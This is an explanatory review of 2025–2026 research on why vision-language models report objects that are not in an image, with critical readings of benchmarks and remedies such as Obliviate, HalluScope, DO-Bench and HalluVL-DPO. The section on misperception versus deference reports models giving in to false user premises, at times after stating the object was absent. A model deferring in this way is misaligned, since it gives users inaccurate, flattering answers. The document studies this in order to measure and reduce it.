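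Language model size made little difference within the LLaVA family. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on covered objects from 49.0 to 51.0 percent. LLaVA-NeXT, which processes images at higher resolution, reached 66.2 percent with 7 billion parameters. The two generations differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that better visual input can reduce errors that seem to come from a prior.

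### Is the bias in the last step?

Li, Zhou and colleagues then tried to find where in LLaVA-1.5 the error arises. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can accurately predict whether a dog is present, the vectors contain that information, even if the model gives the wrong answer.

The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs, half of them with dogs, and tested them on 177 photographs with the dog covered. The probe on the vision encoder's features was right every time. A probe on the image positions in the language model's last layer was right 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.8 percent for the model's own answers. The researchers concluded that the bias lies mainly in the output layer, or language modelling head, which turns the final vector into a score for each word.

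They also looked at the scores this layer gave to object words while the model captioned a photograph of a person, a bed and a remote control. Among the words for objects not in the photograph, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than words for objects that rarely appear with a remote.

The evidence that the output layer causes these errors is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The gap between the last probe and the model's answers is 25 photographs, all involving one kind of object. The correct answer was always no, so a probe biased towards no would also have done well. Each probe also used an average over many positions, whereas the output layer uses only the vector at the last position. The information about the missing dog may never have reached that position, in which case an earlier layer would be the cause.

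*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also probes LLaVA but points to an earlier fault. It reports that the preceding words can cause the model's internal vectors themselves to represent objects that aren't in the image. Both findings could be correct, since a long description gives the model much more text to be misled by than a single question about a dog does.

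### What Obliviate changes

Li, Zhou and colleagues built a remedy, Obliviate, on their conclusion about the output layer. They had each model describe images from its own training data again, then compared the result with the objects in the correct captions. Their software cut out the phrases with invented objects, such as "there is a chair", and trained the model to make those phrases less likely. In simplified form, the training minimises

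$$L = -\log p(\text{correct text}) + \alpha \log p(\text{invented phrase})$$

The first term preserves the model's ability to write normally, and α sets how strongly the second term discourages hallucinated objects. Training changes only the output layer, about 2 percent of the parameters. Setting α too high made LLaVA-1.5 perform worse and sometimes repeat itself.

The table shows results before and after Obliviate. The share of visible objects confirmed after the change follows from the other published scores.

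| Model | Correct no to covered objects | Correct yes to visible objects | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% → 84.2% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8% → 70.4% | 94.4% → 91.6% | 19.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% → 91.6% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% → 90.4% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% → 90.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

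LLaVA-1.5 improved on both tests, but part of its gain on covered objects came from answering "no" more often. It missed 18 percent of visible objects after the change, up from less than 5 percent before. Its overall accuracy still rose from 72.2 to 83.1 percent. The larger Qwen2-VL models' yes-or-no answers changed far more than their descriptions.

Applying the same kind of training to all of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's parameters lowered its F1 on POPEv2 from 81.9 to 80.4 percent, while changing only the output layer raised it to 83.4. This makes the output layer a convenient place to intervene, but it doesn't prove that the errors start there. Lowering the score of the word "chair" can stop the model from mentioning a chair that isn't in the image, whether the mistake came from the vision encoder, the attention layers or the output layer.

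### Why co-occurrence doesn't rule out poor vision

A prior matters most when the visual evidence is weak. If an object is small, blurred or missing from the encoder's features, a model has to rely mostly on what usually appears in such a scene. Its mistakes will then follow the training statistics even if the original fault was visual. So if models invent chairs near tables more often than they invent giraffes there, we can't tell from that alone whether the prior was too strong or the image evidence too weak.

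Labelling errors can add to the pattern. An annotator is more likely to have overlooked a real chair beside a dining table than a real giraffe, so some of the likely objects that models seem to invent may really be in the image. This probably explains only a small part of the effect, because Neuhaus and Hein found few wrong "no" labels in POPE.

A better test would vary the text and the visual evidence separately. Researchers could show a model sharp and blurred copies of the same photograph of a table, each after text that makes a chair likely and after text that doesn't. If the prior only sets the starting odds, sharpening the photograph should multiply the odds of a chair by the same factor after either text. If the text also weakens the model's reading of the image, sharpening should help less when the text suggests a chair. Measuring whether the encoder's features distinguish the two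 copies would help identify errors that begin in vision.

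## Can the wording of a question make a model report an absent object?

Yes, models often name a colour when asked "What colour is the chair?" about an image with no chair. The unstated, wrong assumption that there is a chair is called a false presupposition. *PVFH-Bench* recounts a 1975 finding by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus that questions presupposing an object also made people more likely to report later that they had seen it, even if it had never been there.

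Unlike a language prior, which comes from training, the misleading text here comes from the user, so the errors are harder to interpret. A model that names the colour of a missing chair may have misread the picture, or it may have gone along with the question despite having enough information to reject it. Researchers call the second behaviour deference or sycophancy.

### Four questions about one photograph

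*When Prompts Override Vision* introduces HalluScope, a benchmark that asks four questions about each photograph. (It is unrelated to the work of the same name on finding hallucinated passages.) Two of the questions concern an absent object that would suit the scene. To choose it, the researchers list the objects in an MSCOCO image and score every other object *o* by how strongly it goes with them. They use PMI, which is positive when two objects appear together more often than chance predicts:

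$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{image}} \max\bigl(\text{PMI}(o,s),\, 0\bigr)$$

Suppose a baseball cap has a PMI of 3 with a bat, 1 with sunglasses and −0.5 with a chair. Its score in a scene with all three is 4, because negative values count as zero. The software ranks objects by score and picks the highest-ranked one that it can confirm is absent.

One photograph shows a baseball game with a person, a bat, a belt, sunglasses and a chair. "Baseball cap" was the highest-ranked object that the software judged absent, and the four questions were:

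- "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" (a present object)
- "Is a statue present in the image?" (a random absent object)
- "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" (a plausible absent object)
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" (a false presupposition)

GPT-5 mini wrote the last type of question and judged whether each reply rejected the assumption. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on the 3,000 images whose candidate objects came from MSCOCO's labels.

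| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

Each photograph was paired with all four questions, so subtracting the last column from the second-to-last gives the minimum share of photographs on which a model contradicted itself. In at least 48 percent of the photographs, LLaVA-1.5 said no when asked directly about the plausible object but answered the other question as if the object were there. For Qwen2.5-VL, the minimum is about 17 percent.

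The researchers conclude that text causes most of these hallucinations and that poor vision is a minor factor. They infer that vision is good from the high accuracy on present and random objects. But a model can rule out a statue from a rough impression of a baseball game, while telling a cap from a helmet requires more visual detail. The drop from 91.1 to 54.6 percent could therefore be partly due to poor vision.

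The drop from 54.6 to 6.3 percent is better evidence about wording, since the photograph and the object stay the same. But the questions differ in more than the presupposition. The direct questions end with an instruction to answer yes or no, while the last one asks for a logo and gives the model no ready-made way to say that there is no cap.

### Labels from other models

Software determined which objects were absent, and the researchers report no human check. The detector Grounding DINO searched each image for the named object. The object counted as present if the detector's confidence was above 0.6 and absent if it found no match. Qwen2-VL-7B classified the cases in between. In the baseball photograph, this check reversed an earlier detector's report of a cap. Batters normally wear helmets, so the correction is probably right, but some of these classifications must be close.

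Qwen2-VL-7B is also one of the models tested. It did better than its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on plausible absent objects but worse on false presuppositions. Its better result on absent objects may be due to its role in the labelling, because its answers determined the labels in doubtful cases.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the effect of the presupposition. If the cap is in the photograph after all, a model that sees it is marked wrong on both questions, so the gap between them stays the same. The judge is also told to count an uncertain reply as a rejection, which favours the models.

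### Does the absent object have to be plausible?

HalluScope has no presupposing questions about unlikely objects, such as "What is the statue in the baseball game made of?", so it can't show whether a presupposition misleads models about those objects too. *PVFH-Bench* includes that comparison. For each of 258 MSCOCO photographs, Qwen3.5-Plus picked a visible object and an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The presupposing questions ask where the absent object is, for instance whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the picture.

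| Question | Average accuracy of ten models |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? (present) | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? (absent lookalike) | 77.8% |
| Where is the object? (ordinary absent object) | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? (absent lookalike) | 43.5% |

A question that presupposed an absent object was enough to mislead the models about a quarter of the time. When the absent object resembled something in the picture, the error rate roughly doubled, to 56.5 percent. This difference shows that the models' answers depended on what they detected in the picture as well as on the question's wording.

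These labels are better supported than HalluScope's. People checked a sample and agreed that 113 of the 114 objects labeled absent were absent. With GPT-5.4 mini as a second judge, the gap between lookalikes and ordinary objects was almost the same (28.0 points instead of 29.3). The choice of judge mattered more for Seed-2.0-Lite, whose score on lookalikes fell from 68.6 to 54.3 percent. This happened because its replies often stated that the object was absent and then gave a position for a substitute, and the two judges graded such replies differently.

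### When the user claims to be certain

Users can also state a falsehood outright. *DO-Bench* varies how strongly they state it and, separately, how easy the object in question is to see. Its 124 scenes have ten test items each. An image generator drew each scene with one unusual object, then erased an object people would expect there. Five annotators reviewed every image.

Four of the ten items ask whether the unusual object is present. The first asks neutrally, and in the other three the user first says "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that there is no such object. Another four items follow the same pattern for the erased object, but the user's statements push towards a wrong yes. The last two repeat the neutral question about the unusual object with closer views, one showing the object with its immediate surroundings (the cluster view) and the other showing it almost alone (the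 crop view).

Two scores summarise the results. PerceptionAbility uses the closer views, where FN is the percentage of present objects that the model denies:

$$\text{PerceptionAbility} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{FN}_{\text{cluster}} + \text{FN}_{\text{crop}}\right)$$

PriorRobust covers all four levels of pressure. If $a_0$ to $a_3$ are the shares of present objects denied at each level, the normalised area under the error curve is

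$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{a_0}{2} + a_1 + a_2 + \tfrac{a_3}{2}\right)$$

*B* is the same quantity for false yes answers about the erased object, and

$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\right)$$

Suppose that, as the pressure rises, a model denies 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent of the present objects and reports 5, 5, 10 and 15 percent of the erased ones. Then *A* is 31.7 percent, *B* is 8.3 percent and PriorRobust is 80.

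| Model | Accuracy (%) | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The names of both scores are somewhat misleading. PerceptionAbility counts only denials as errors, so a model that always says yes gets 100, and InstructBLIP-7B's high score may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. PriorRobust includes errors on the neutral question, so a model that was wrong 40 percent of the time at every level would score 60, even though the user's claims had no effect on it.

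A model that gave the same answer to every question would get a PriorRobust of 50. LLaVA-1.5 got 21.8, so something must have pushed it towards wrong answers. The cause could be the user's statements or the scene itself, since the present object is unusual and the absent one is expected. Error rates at each level of user certainty help to separate the two. In many of the open models, denials rose as the user sounded more certain, while the image stayed the same.

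The commercial models, which were recent when the benchmark came out in April 2026, resisted this pressure much better than the open models. Small gaps between the commercial models mean little, because scores can change with the template. When the researchers used other families of templates, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's PriorRobust score ranged from 61.6 to 73.1, a wider spread than the ten points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

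### Do the text and the image act separately?

The same benchmark helps to show whether misleading text also makes a model worse at reading the image. The researchers tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of certainty level and view of the present object. A closer view reduced denials at each level of certainty, and greater certainty increased denials in each view. For most of the models, the effect of certainty was roughly the same in all three views.

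If text and image contribute separately, we would expect parallel lines. Suppose a closer view divides the odds of a false denial by four. If the odds start at 4 to 1, the denial rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, and if they start even, it falls from 50 to 20 percent, a drop of 30 points in both cases.

The parallel lines therefore count against coupling, but only in a narrow case. All four models belong to one family, and one of them denied nearly everything at the highest level, which left little room for a difference between views. The experiment also covers only false denials of present objects, and nobody repeated it with the erased objects, where the error would be a hallucination.

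### Does a harsher tone make it worse?

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the image fixed and varied how forcefully they asked about it. Their Ghost-100 set has 100 synthetic images in each of six categories, such as a badge with an illegible name or a clock with no readable time. At the lowest of five levels of force, they asked whether the name was clearly visible. At the second, they politely asked the model to try to transcribe it, and at the fifth, they demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Annotators counted any invented name or time as a hallucination.

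In all three models tested, hallucination rose sharply from the first level to the second, then fell at the third level in Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth in Qwen2-VL-7B and the fifth in MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording triggers the refusals that models learn in safety training.

A refusal doesn't always indicate better grounding. In one published example, the model answered the harshest prompt by declining to disclose the name on the badge for privacy reasons. This counts as correct because the response contains no invented name, but it implies that there was a name to disclose. The prompts also differ in more than tone. The first level asks for a yes or no and the second for a transcription, which could account for much of the initial jump. In the published examples, the harshest prompt for clocks asks for "the name on the clock".

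Most of this concerns unreadable details rather than absent objects. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) added two categories in which the scene or a person's actions suggest an object that isn't there, and the model has to say whether the object is present or absent. Several of the nine models almost never said the absent object was present, however strong the pressure, though they readily invented names and times. So a demanding tone may do little harm when the prompt offers "absent" as an answer and doesn't assume that the object exists.

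The exact rates are less certain. An automated check confirmed that 717 of the 800 images met the design, so about a tenth are unconfirmed. Jiang and colleagues also give two different average hallucination rates for InternVL2.5-8B, 3.4 percent in the text and 14.4 percent in a table.

### Misperception or deference?

Some models' written reasoning suggests that they defer to the user's question. In one *PVFH-Bench* example, the question was whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, but the picture had no plate. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it was confident there was no plate, then added, "But I have to answer the question." It considered which of two other signs the user might have mistaken for a plate and answered "right".

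Having models reason before answering made these errors more common. Across five models, accuracy on presupposing questions about lookalikes fell from 60.9 to 40.2 percent. For Qwen3.5-Plus it fell from 74.8 to 36.8 percent, while its accuracy on direct questions about the same objects hardly changed (79.8 and 78.3 percent). More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the presupposing questions involved objects that they had correctly rejected when asked directly. An inability to tell lookalikes apart, such as a magazine and a newspaper, can't explain those errors, although some of the correct rejections may have been lucky guesses.

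The magazine example is less clear. When asked about the magazine, the same model described "a newspaper or a large magazine" and then located it. The model may have been unsure what the picture showed, and the wording of the question led it to the wrong answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gives criteria for distinguishing such doubt from deference when a user states a wrong belief. One sign of deference is that a model reaches the right answer and then reverses it without citing new visual evidence. Another is that it acknowledges the right answer and then reinterprets the picture to fit the user's belief. The licence plate example fits the second sign well, but the magazine example doesn't. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer.

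*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts with pictures whose objects a model counts correctly, for example three waterlilies, and asks it to describe the four waterlilies in the image. With two to four objects, the three models tested repeated the false number in about 20 to 40 percent of cases. With more than four, they did so in up to 80 or 90 percent.

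The researchers then disabled between three and ten attention heads, small units within the language model's attention layers. This cut the share of responses that repeated the false number from 42.6–64.1 percent to 1.4–10.2 percent, and raised the share that gave the true number from 31–46 percent to 71–78 percent. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The models must therefore have had the information needed to count correctly, and something in the language model was replacing the correct count with the user's number.

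However, deference to the user and weak vision can both contribute to the same error. Models were more likely to accept a false number of flowers when they had been less confident of the true one, though the link was moderate in two models and very weak in the third. Low confidence would likewise make a model more likely to accept an absent object when the image contains a lookalike.

Researchers sometimes use another model to sort errors into deference and misperception, but those labels can also be wrong. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced pictures with a black image and checked whether nine models still answered the question. They use "visual sycophancy" for cases where a model's output probabilities reflect the black image but the model makes up an answer anyway. Earlier versions of the paper applied this label to 75.9 percent of cases, but the corrected figure is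 28.1 percent.

The original test for sycophancy checked whether a model's own response was more probable than a fixed refusal such as "The image is completely black." It nearly always is, even when the response is a refusal, so 4,299 refusals counted as sycophancy. Qwen3-VL-32B made up an answer in only 1.1 percent of cases but was labeled sycophantic in 98.9 percent. The corrected test checks what the response says. The word "sycophancy" still goes beyond the evidence, since no user was pressing the model to agree, and Hong and Quan say they don't mean it was seeking approval.

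### Training models to reject the assumption

Training data may help to teach models this habit. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that a model learns to accept whatever a question assumes if every training question is about an object that is present. Its examples include a question that confuses a scooter with a bicycle. Versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained only on questions about present objects described the object the question assumed, although it wasn't in the picture. A version trained to write neutral descriptions named the object that was there and rejected the question. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the difference occurs.

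*When Prompts Override Vision* tries to correct the habit with HalluVL-DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer is grounded in the image and the other contains a hallucination. The model under training writes most of the answers itself, with true or false hints about which objects are present. For each pair, training minimises

$$L = -\,w \log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r_{\text{grounded}} - r_{\text{hallucinated}})\bigr), \qquad r = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}$$

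Here *r* measures how much more likely training has made an answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the grounded answer becomes more likely relative to the hallucinated one. The weight *w* is larger for pairs whose answers clearly disagree, such as when one says an object is absent and the other describes it.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over HalluScope's two image sets. Antidote is an earlier method of the same kind, which the researchers rebuilt for comparison.

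| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| with Antidote | 94.9 | 88.3 | 53.9 | 81.8 |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 84.3 | 95.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 92.0 | 96.4 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

Antidote trained LLaVA-1.5 to reject most false presuppositions, but the model became slightly worse at rejecting the same objects when asked about them directly. Qwen2-VL also improved greatly on presuppositions but not on direct questions. In both cases, training changed how the model treated the question without making it better at detecting absent objects, as we would expect if much of the original problem was deference to the question.

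The trained models also reject some true presuppositions. On CP-Bench, a test with 750 true and 750 false presuppositions, the original LLaVA-1.5 accepted nearly all of them. After training with HalluVL-DPO, it rejected 73.5 percent of the false ones but also 27.6 percent of the true ones. Its average accuracy over the two kinds still rose from 50 to 73 percent, so it had become better at telling them apart. Qwen2-VL's average rose from 54 to 72 percent.

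Descriptions seemed to improve as well, with the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object falling from 53 to 14.8 percent. But the comparison doesn't include recall, and one of the three ways of making training pairs for descriptions shortened Qwen2-VL's captions by more than 70 percent when used on its own. Some of the reduction may therefore come from naming fewer objects.

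HalluVL-DPO adjusts only the language model and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. It made LLaVA-1.5 better at telling present objects from plausible absent ones, and average accuracy on the two direct questions rose from about 77 to 83 percent. The image features must therefore already have contained some information that the original model did not use.

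## Does aligning image features with text cause hallucination or reduce it?

Aligning image features with text can cause hallucination or reduce it, because "alignment" can mean two changes that don't always occur together. Training can push image features towards directions that all text shares, whatever its subject, or it can make a photograph's features match its correct description. In 2026, one team raised POPE scores by removing shared text directions from image features, and another raised them by training image features to match the correct text more closely. Both teams used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

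### The case that alignment goes too far

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that aligning image features too closely with text causes hallucination. Attention compares vectors by multiplying them together, so image vectors and word vectors need a common coordinate system. They argue that training creates one through a shortcut, giving every visual token a large component in the directions where text vectors vary most. This component carries no information about the image, and in their view it obscures visual detail.

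The first step of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a language model multiplies vectors by learned matrices before comparing them. Image and word vectors can therefore start far apart and still interact, as they do in Lee and colleagues' 743-billion-parameter model. Over-alignment may well happen, but attention doesn't make it inevitable.

To find the text directions, Saini and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the token vectors of captions from the pretraining data. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary second most, and so on. The leading directions were nearly the same for captions from different datasets, while the later ones differed. The leading ones therefore seem to reflect text in general rather than any particular subject.

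The team then measured how much of each visual token lies in the text directions. If *m* is the average text vector, $k_1,\dots,k_K$ are the text directions and $v_j$ is one of *M* visual tokens at layer *l*, the alignment score is

$$z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \bigl((v_j - m)\cdot k_i\bigr)\,k_i, \qquad \text{Align}(l) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\lVert z_j\rVert}{\lVert v_j - m\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the tokens lie entirely within the text directions, and 0 means they are perpendicular to all of them. The score was high in the early and middle layers of the language model, but it dropped sharply when the researchers left out the leading directions. They concluded that the language bias lies in those directions.

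Some of that drop follows from how the score is calculated. Suppose a visual token, after subtracting *m*, is (6, 2, 3), and the text directions are axes 1 and 2. The token's length is 7, and the part within the text directions, (6, 2, 0), has length 6.32, so the score is 6.32/7, or 0.90. Without axis 1, only (0, 2, 0) remains, and the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Removing a direction never raises the score, and it lowers the score of any vector with a component in that direction.

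The vector (2, 6, 3) also starts at 0.90 but falls only to 0.86 without axis 1. A large drop therefore shows that much of the tokens' length lies along the leading text directions, but not that this length represents a language bias or leads to invented objects.

A high score should also be compared with a baseline. With *K* text directions in a space of *d* dimensions, a vector in a random direction scores about $\sqrt{K/d}$, which is 0.5 for 1,024 directions out of 4,096. The formula also subtracts the average text vector rather than the average image vector, so the score includes any constant offset between images and text that lies along the text directions. That offset is the same for every image, so it can't by itself make a model expect chairs near tables.

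### Removing the text directions

Experiments that change the vectors are better evidence. Saini and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect the 80 MSCOCO categories from the visual tokens at each layer. Removing the leading text directions improved detection at every layer. Removing a direction can't add information about the image, so the information about objects must have been there already, in a form that was harder for these classifiers to use. This result doesn't show whether it was also harder for the language model to use.

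The team also collected images that contain a dining table but lack an object that usually appears with one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. On average, removing the text directions more than halved the rate at which the model reported these missing objects. This test comes closest to measuring the co-occurrence errors that the hypothesis is about. But it has no unlikely objects for comparison, so a model that had become less likely to name any object would show the same improvement.

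The remedy needs no training. For each visual token, the software subtracts the part that lies along the *k* leading text directions:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl((v - m)\cdot k_i\bigr)\,k_i$$

In the example, removing axis 1 turns (6, 2, 3) into (0, 2, 3). The table shows what happened to the two models.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score (%) | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
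| CHAIR_s (%) | 35.2 → 29.8 | 52.8 → 45.6 |
| CHAIR_i (%) | 10.4 → 8.2 | 15.8 → 13.0 |
| Recall in the CHAIR test (%) | 67.1 → 67.5 | 77.9 → 75.1 |
| AMBER responses with an invented object (%) | 28.6 → 25.1 | 38.8 → 29.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated fewer objects and still named as many real ones. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR scores also fell, but so did its recall. If we treat one minus CHAIR_i as precision, its F1 fell from about 80.9 to 80.6 percent, so its descriptions became more cautious but not better overall. The POPE gains of about one point are small enough that wrong labels could affect the result.

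It is less clear why the removal works. When Saini and colleagues decoded individual image patches into their most likely words, they got commas, "a" or "in" before the removal and words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" after it. These are selected examples, but they fit the idea that the leading directions carry general features of text.

They fit less well with the claim that those directions carry statistics about which objects appear together. The fine-tuning experiments removed only two directions. Two numbers per token can mark a vector as resembling text, but they can hardly encode which objects tend to appear beside a table, on a beach and in a bathroom.

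A simpler explanation is that the removal strengthens the visual signal. These language models rescale each vector to a standard size before attention. In the example, the vector's length falls from 7 to 3.6, so rescaling gives the remaining 2 and 3 almost twice their former weight. The language prior stays the same, but the visual evidence against it is stronger, as in the odds example of the table without chairs. Removing equally large directions unrelated to text would help test this, but the published ablations vary only the number of directions and the layer.

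Saini and colleagues also built the removal into training. They fine-tuned only the projector, with and without the two leading directions, keeping everything else the same. On aerial photographs, Qwen2.5-VL reached a caption score of 74.7 with the removal and 72.3 without it, and LLaVA-1.5 reached 65.4 and 63.5. On pictures containing text, the removal raised the score by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5. But the score, CLAIR, comes from a language model that rates overall agreement with a reference caption, so these gains don't necessarily mean fewer invented objects.

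### The older view that the gap is too wide

Before 2026, most researchers who linked hallucination to alignment blamed too little alignment. *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2023) reports that in existing models, image and text vectors lay far apart, and the vectors of correct and hallucinated captions were mixed together. Bai and colleagues explain in their survey that the paper's method, HACL, is based on the idea that an ideal projector would blend the image and text distributions. HACL adds a training loss that pulls an image towards its correct caption and pushes hallucinated captions away.

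Models trained this way hallucinated less. But the loss both narrows the modality gap and pushes wrong captions away, and the second change could reduce hallucination even if the gap stayed the same.

An earlier experiment in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* cast doubt on overall closeness. The researchers attached a text decoder to CLIP's image encoder, pretrained the model further with different objectives on three million captioned images, and then fine-tuned each version on MSCOCO captions. The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object. The second column uses NoCaps, a set of images with many objects that MSCOCO lacks.

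| Extra pretraining | MSCOCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Match whole images to whole captions | 11.7 | 33.8 |
| Match patches to words | 11.3 | 32.9 |
| Write captions | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Write captions and fill in hidden object names | 9.0 | 13.1 |

Matching whole images to whole captions made no difference to hallucination, and matching patches to words reduced it slightly. Learning to write captions helped far more, especially on unfamiliar objects. Training the model to restore the hidden names of objects in the image cut hallucination on MSCOCO by a further 17.4 percent, compared with only 1.7 percent when random words were hidden instead.

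So it mattered which connections between image and text the training rewarded. However, CLIP's encoder had already learned from 400 million matched pairs, so another three million may have added little. The models were also small by today's standards, and their captions were short.

### Do wrong answers come with a poor match?

In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for closer alignment. They use the term "visual-origin hallucination" for errors that start with faulty image features or a poor match between image and text. They expect these errors to matter most in short answers, where the model has generated little text that could mislead it.

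They asked LLaVA-1.5 ten POPE-style questions about each MSCOCO image. An image counted as correct if the model got all ten right, and as hallucinated otherwise. They then sampled 500 images of each kind and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of each image and its human-written caption. The average was 0.158 for the correct images and −0.122 for the hallucinated ones.

The difference is clear but has several possible causes. A photograph with many objects is harder to sum up in one caption and gives a model more chances to make mistakes, so the number of objects could explain the difference. The hallucinated group also includes images where the model only overlooked something. Xu and colleagues describe separate image and text encoders in one place and the model's last-layer vectors in another, so it is hard to tell which vectors produced the numbers. This matters because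 such similarities vary by layer.

The researchers also mapped which parts of each picture influenced the answer. When the object was present, the influence was more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones, as if the model had missed the object. When the object was absent, it was more concentrated for wrong answers, often on something that resembled the object. The differences in spread were 5.1 and 6.2 percent. This suggests that some false "yes" answers begin with a lookalike in the image rather than an expectation from text.

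One experiment tested cause and effect by changing LLaVA-1.5's visual input and measuring its average POPE accuracy, which was 84.2 percent before any changes. Adding noise lowered accuracy to 73.9 percent, and shrinking the image to 112 by 112 pixels lowered it to 75.1 percent. Switching to a weaker CLIP encoder lowered it to 82.2 percent, while switching to SigLIP, a stronger encoder, raised it to 86.4 percent.

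Better image features therefore lead to better answers. This supports the view that some errors start in the image features, but it doesn't show that a closer match to text makes the features better, because the encoders also differ in their training and the detail they capture. Poor features are also a problem on the over-alignment account, because they make the model rely more on its language prior.

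### What contrastive fine-tuning changes

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Adversarial Contrastive Fine-Tuning (ACFT), starts by altering 3,000 images so that LLaVA answers incorrectly. An optimiser adjusts each image's pixels in 100 small steps, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 255. This produces two nearly identical versions of each image, and LLaVA answers correctly only for the original.

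Training then raises the similarity between the text and the original image and lowers it for the altered one. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are these two similarities, the contrastive part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \exp(s^-/\tau)}$$

where τ is 0.05. The full loss adds a quarter of this to the ordinary next-word loss. Training updates the encoder, the projector and the language model, so any improvement could arise in any of them.

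The researchers think such small changes succeed because the model's image features lie close to the point where it would hallucinate. But ordinary image classifiers also give absurd answers after tiny, carefully chosen changes, which photographs don't normally contain. The attack therefore shows that the features are fragile, but it doesn't show that this fragility causes everyday errors.

ACFT raised accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE for all three main models. The false-yes rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

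| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes to present objects (%) | Yes to absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.9 → 84.1 | 91.1 → 90.5 | 35.3 → 22.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.0 → 77.1 | 79.1 → 70.8 | 39.1 → 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 → 87.7 | 77.8 → 85.2 | 5.0 → 9.8 |

After ACFT, LLaVA-1.5 reported far fewer absent objects and still recognised almost as many present ones. MiniGPT-4's false-yes rate fell further, but it also missed more present objects. Qwen2.5-VL recognised more present objects, but its false-yes rate roughly doubled, and the same happened on the other two versions of POPE. ACFT therefore made Qwen2.5-VL worse on the narrow definition of object hallucination, even though the model's accuracy improved.

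Extra training alone doesn't explain LLaVA's gains. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data raised its average accuracy from 84.2 to 85.1 percent, compared with 88.1 for ACFT. Replacing the altered images with unrelated ones lowered accuracy on the adversarial version to 48.3 percent, worse than guessing. Training with unrelated images also rewarded closeness between an image and its text, but almost any feature could separate the two images in a pair, so the model didn't have to single out the object in question.

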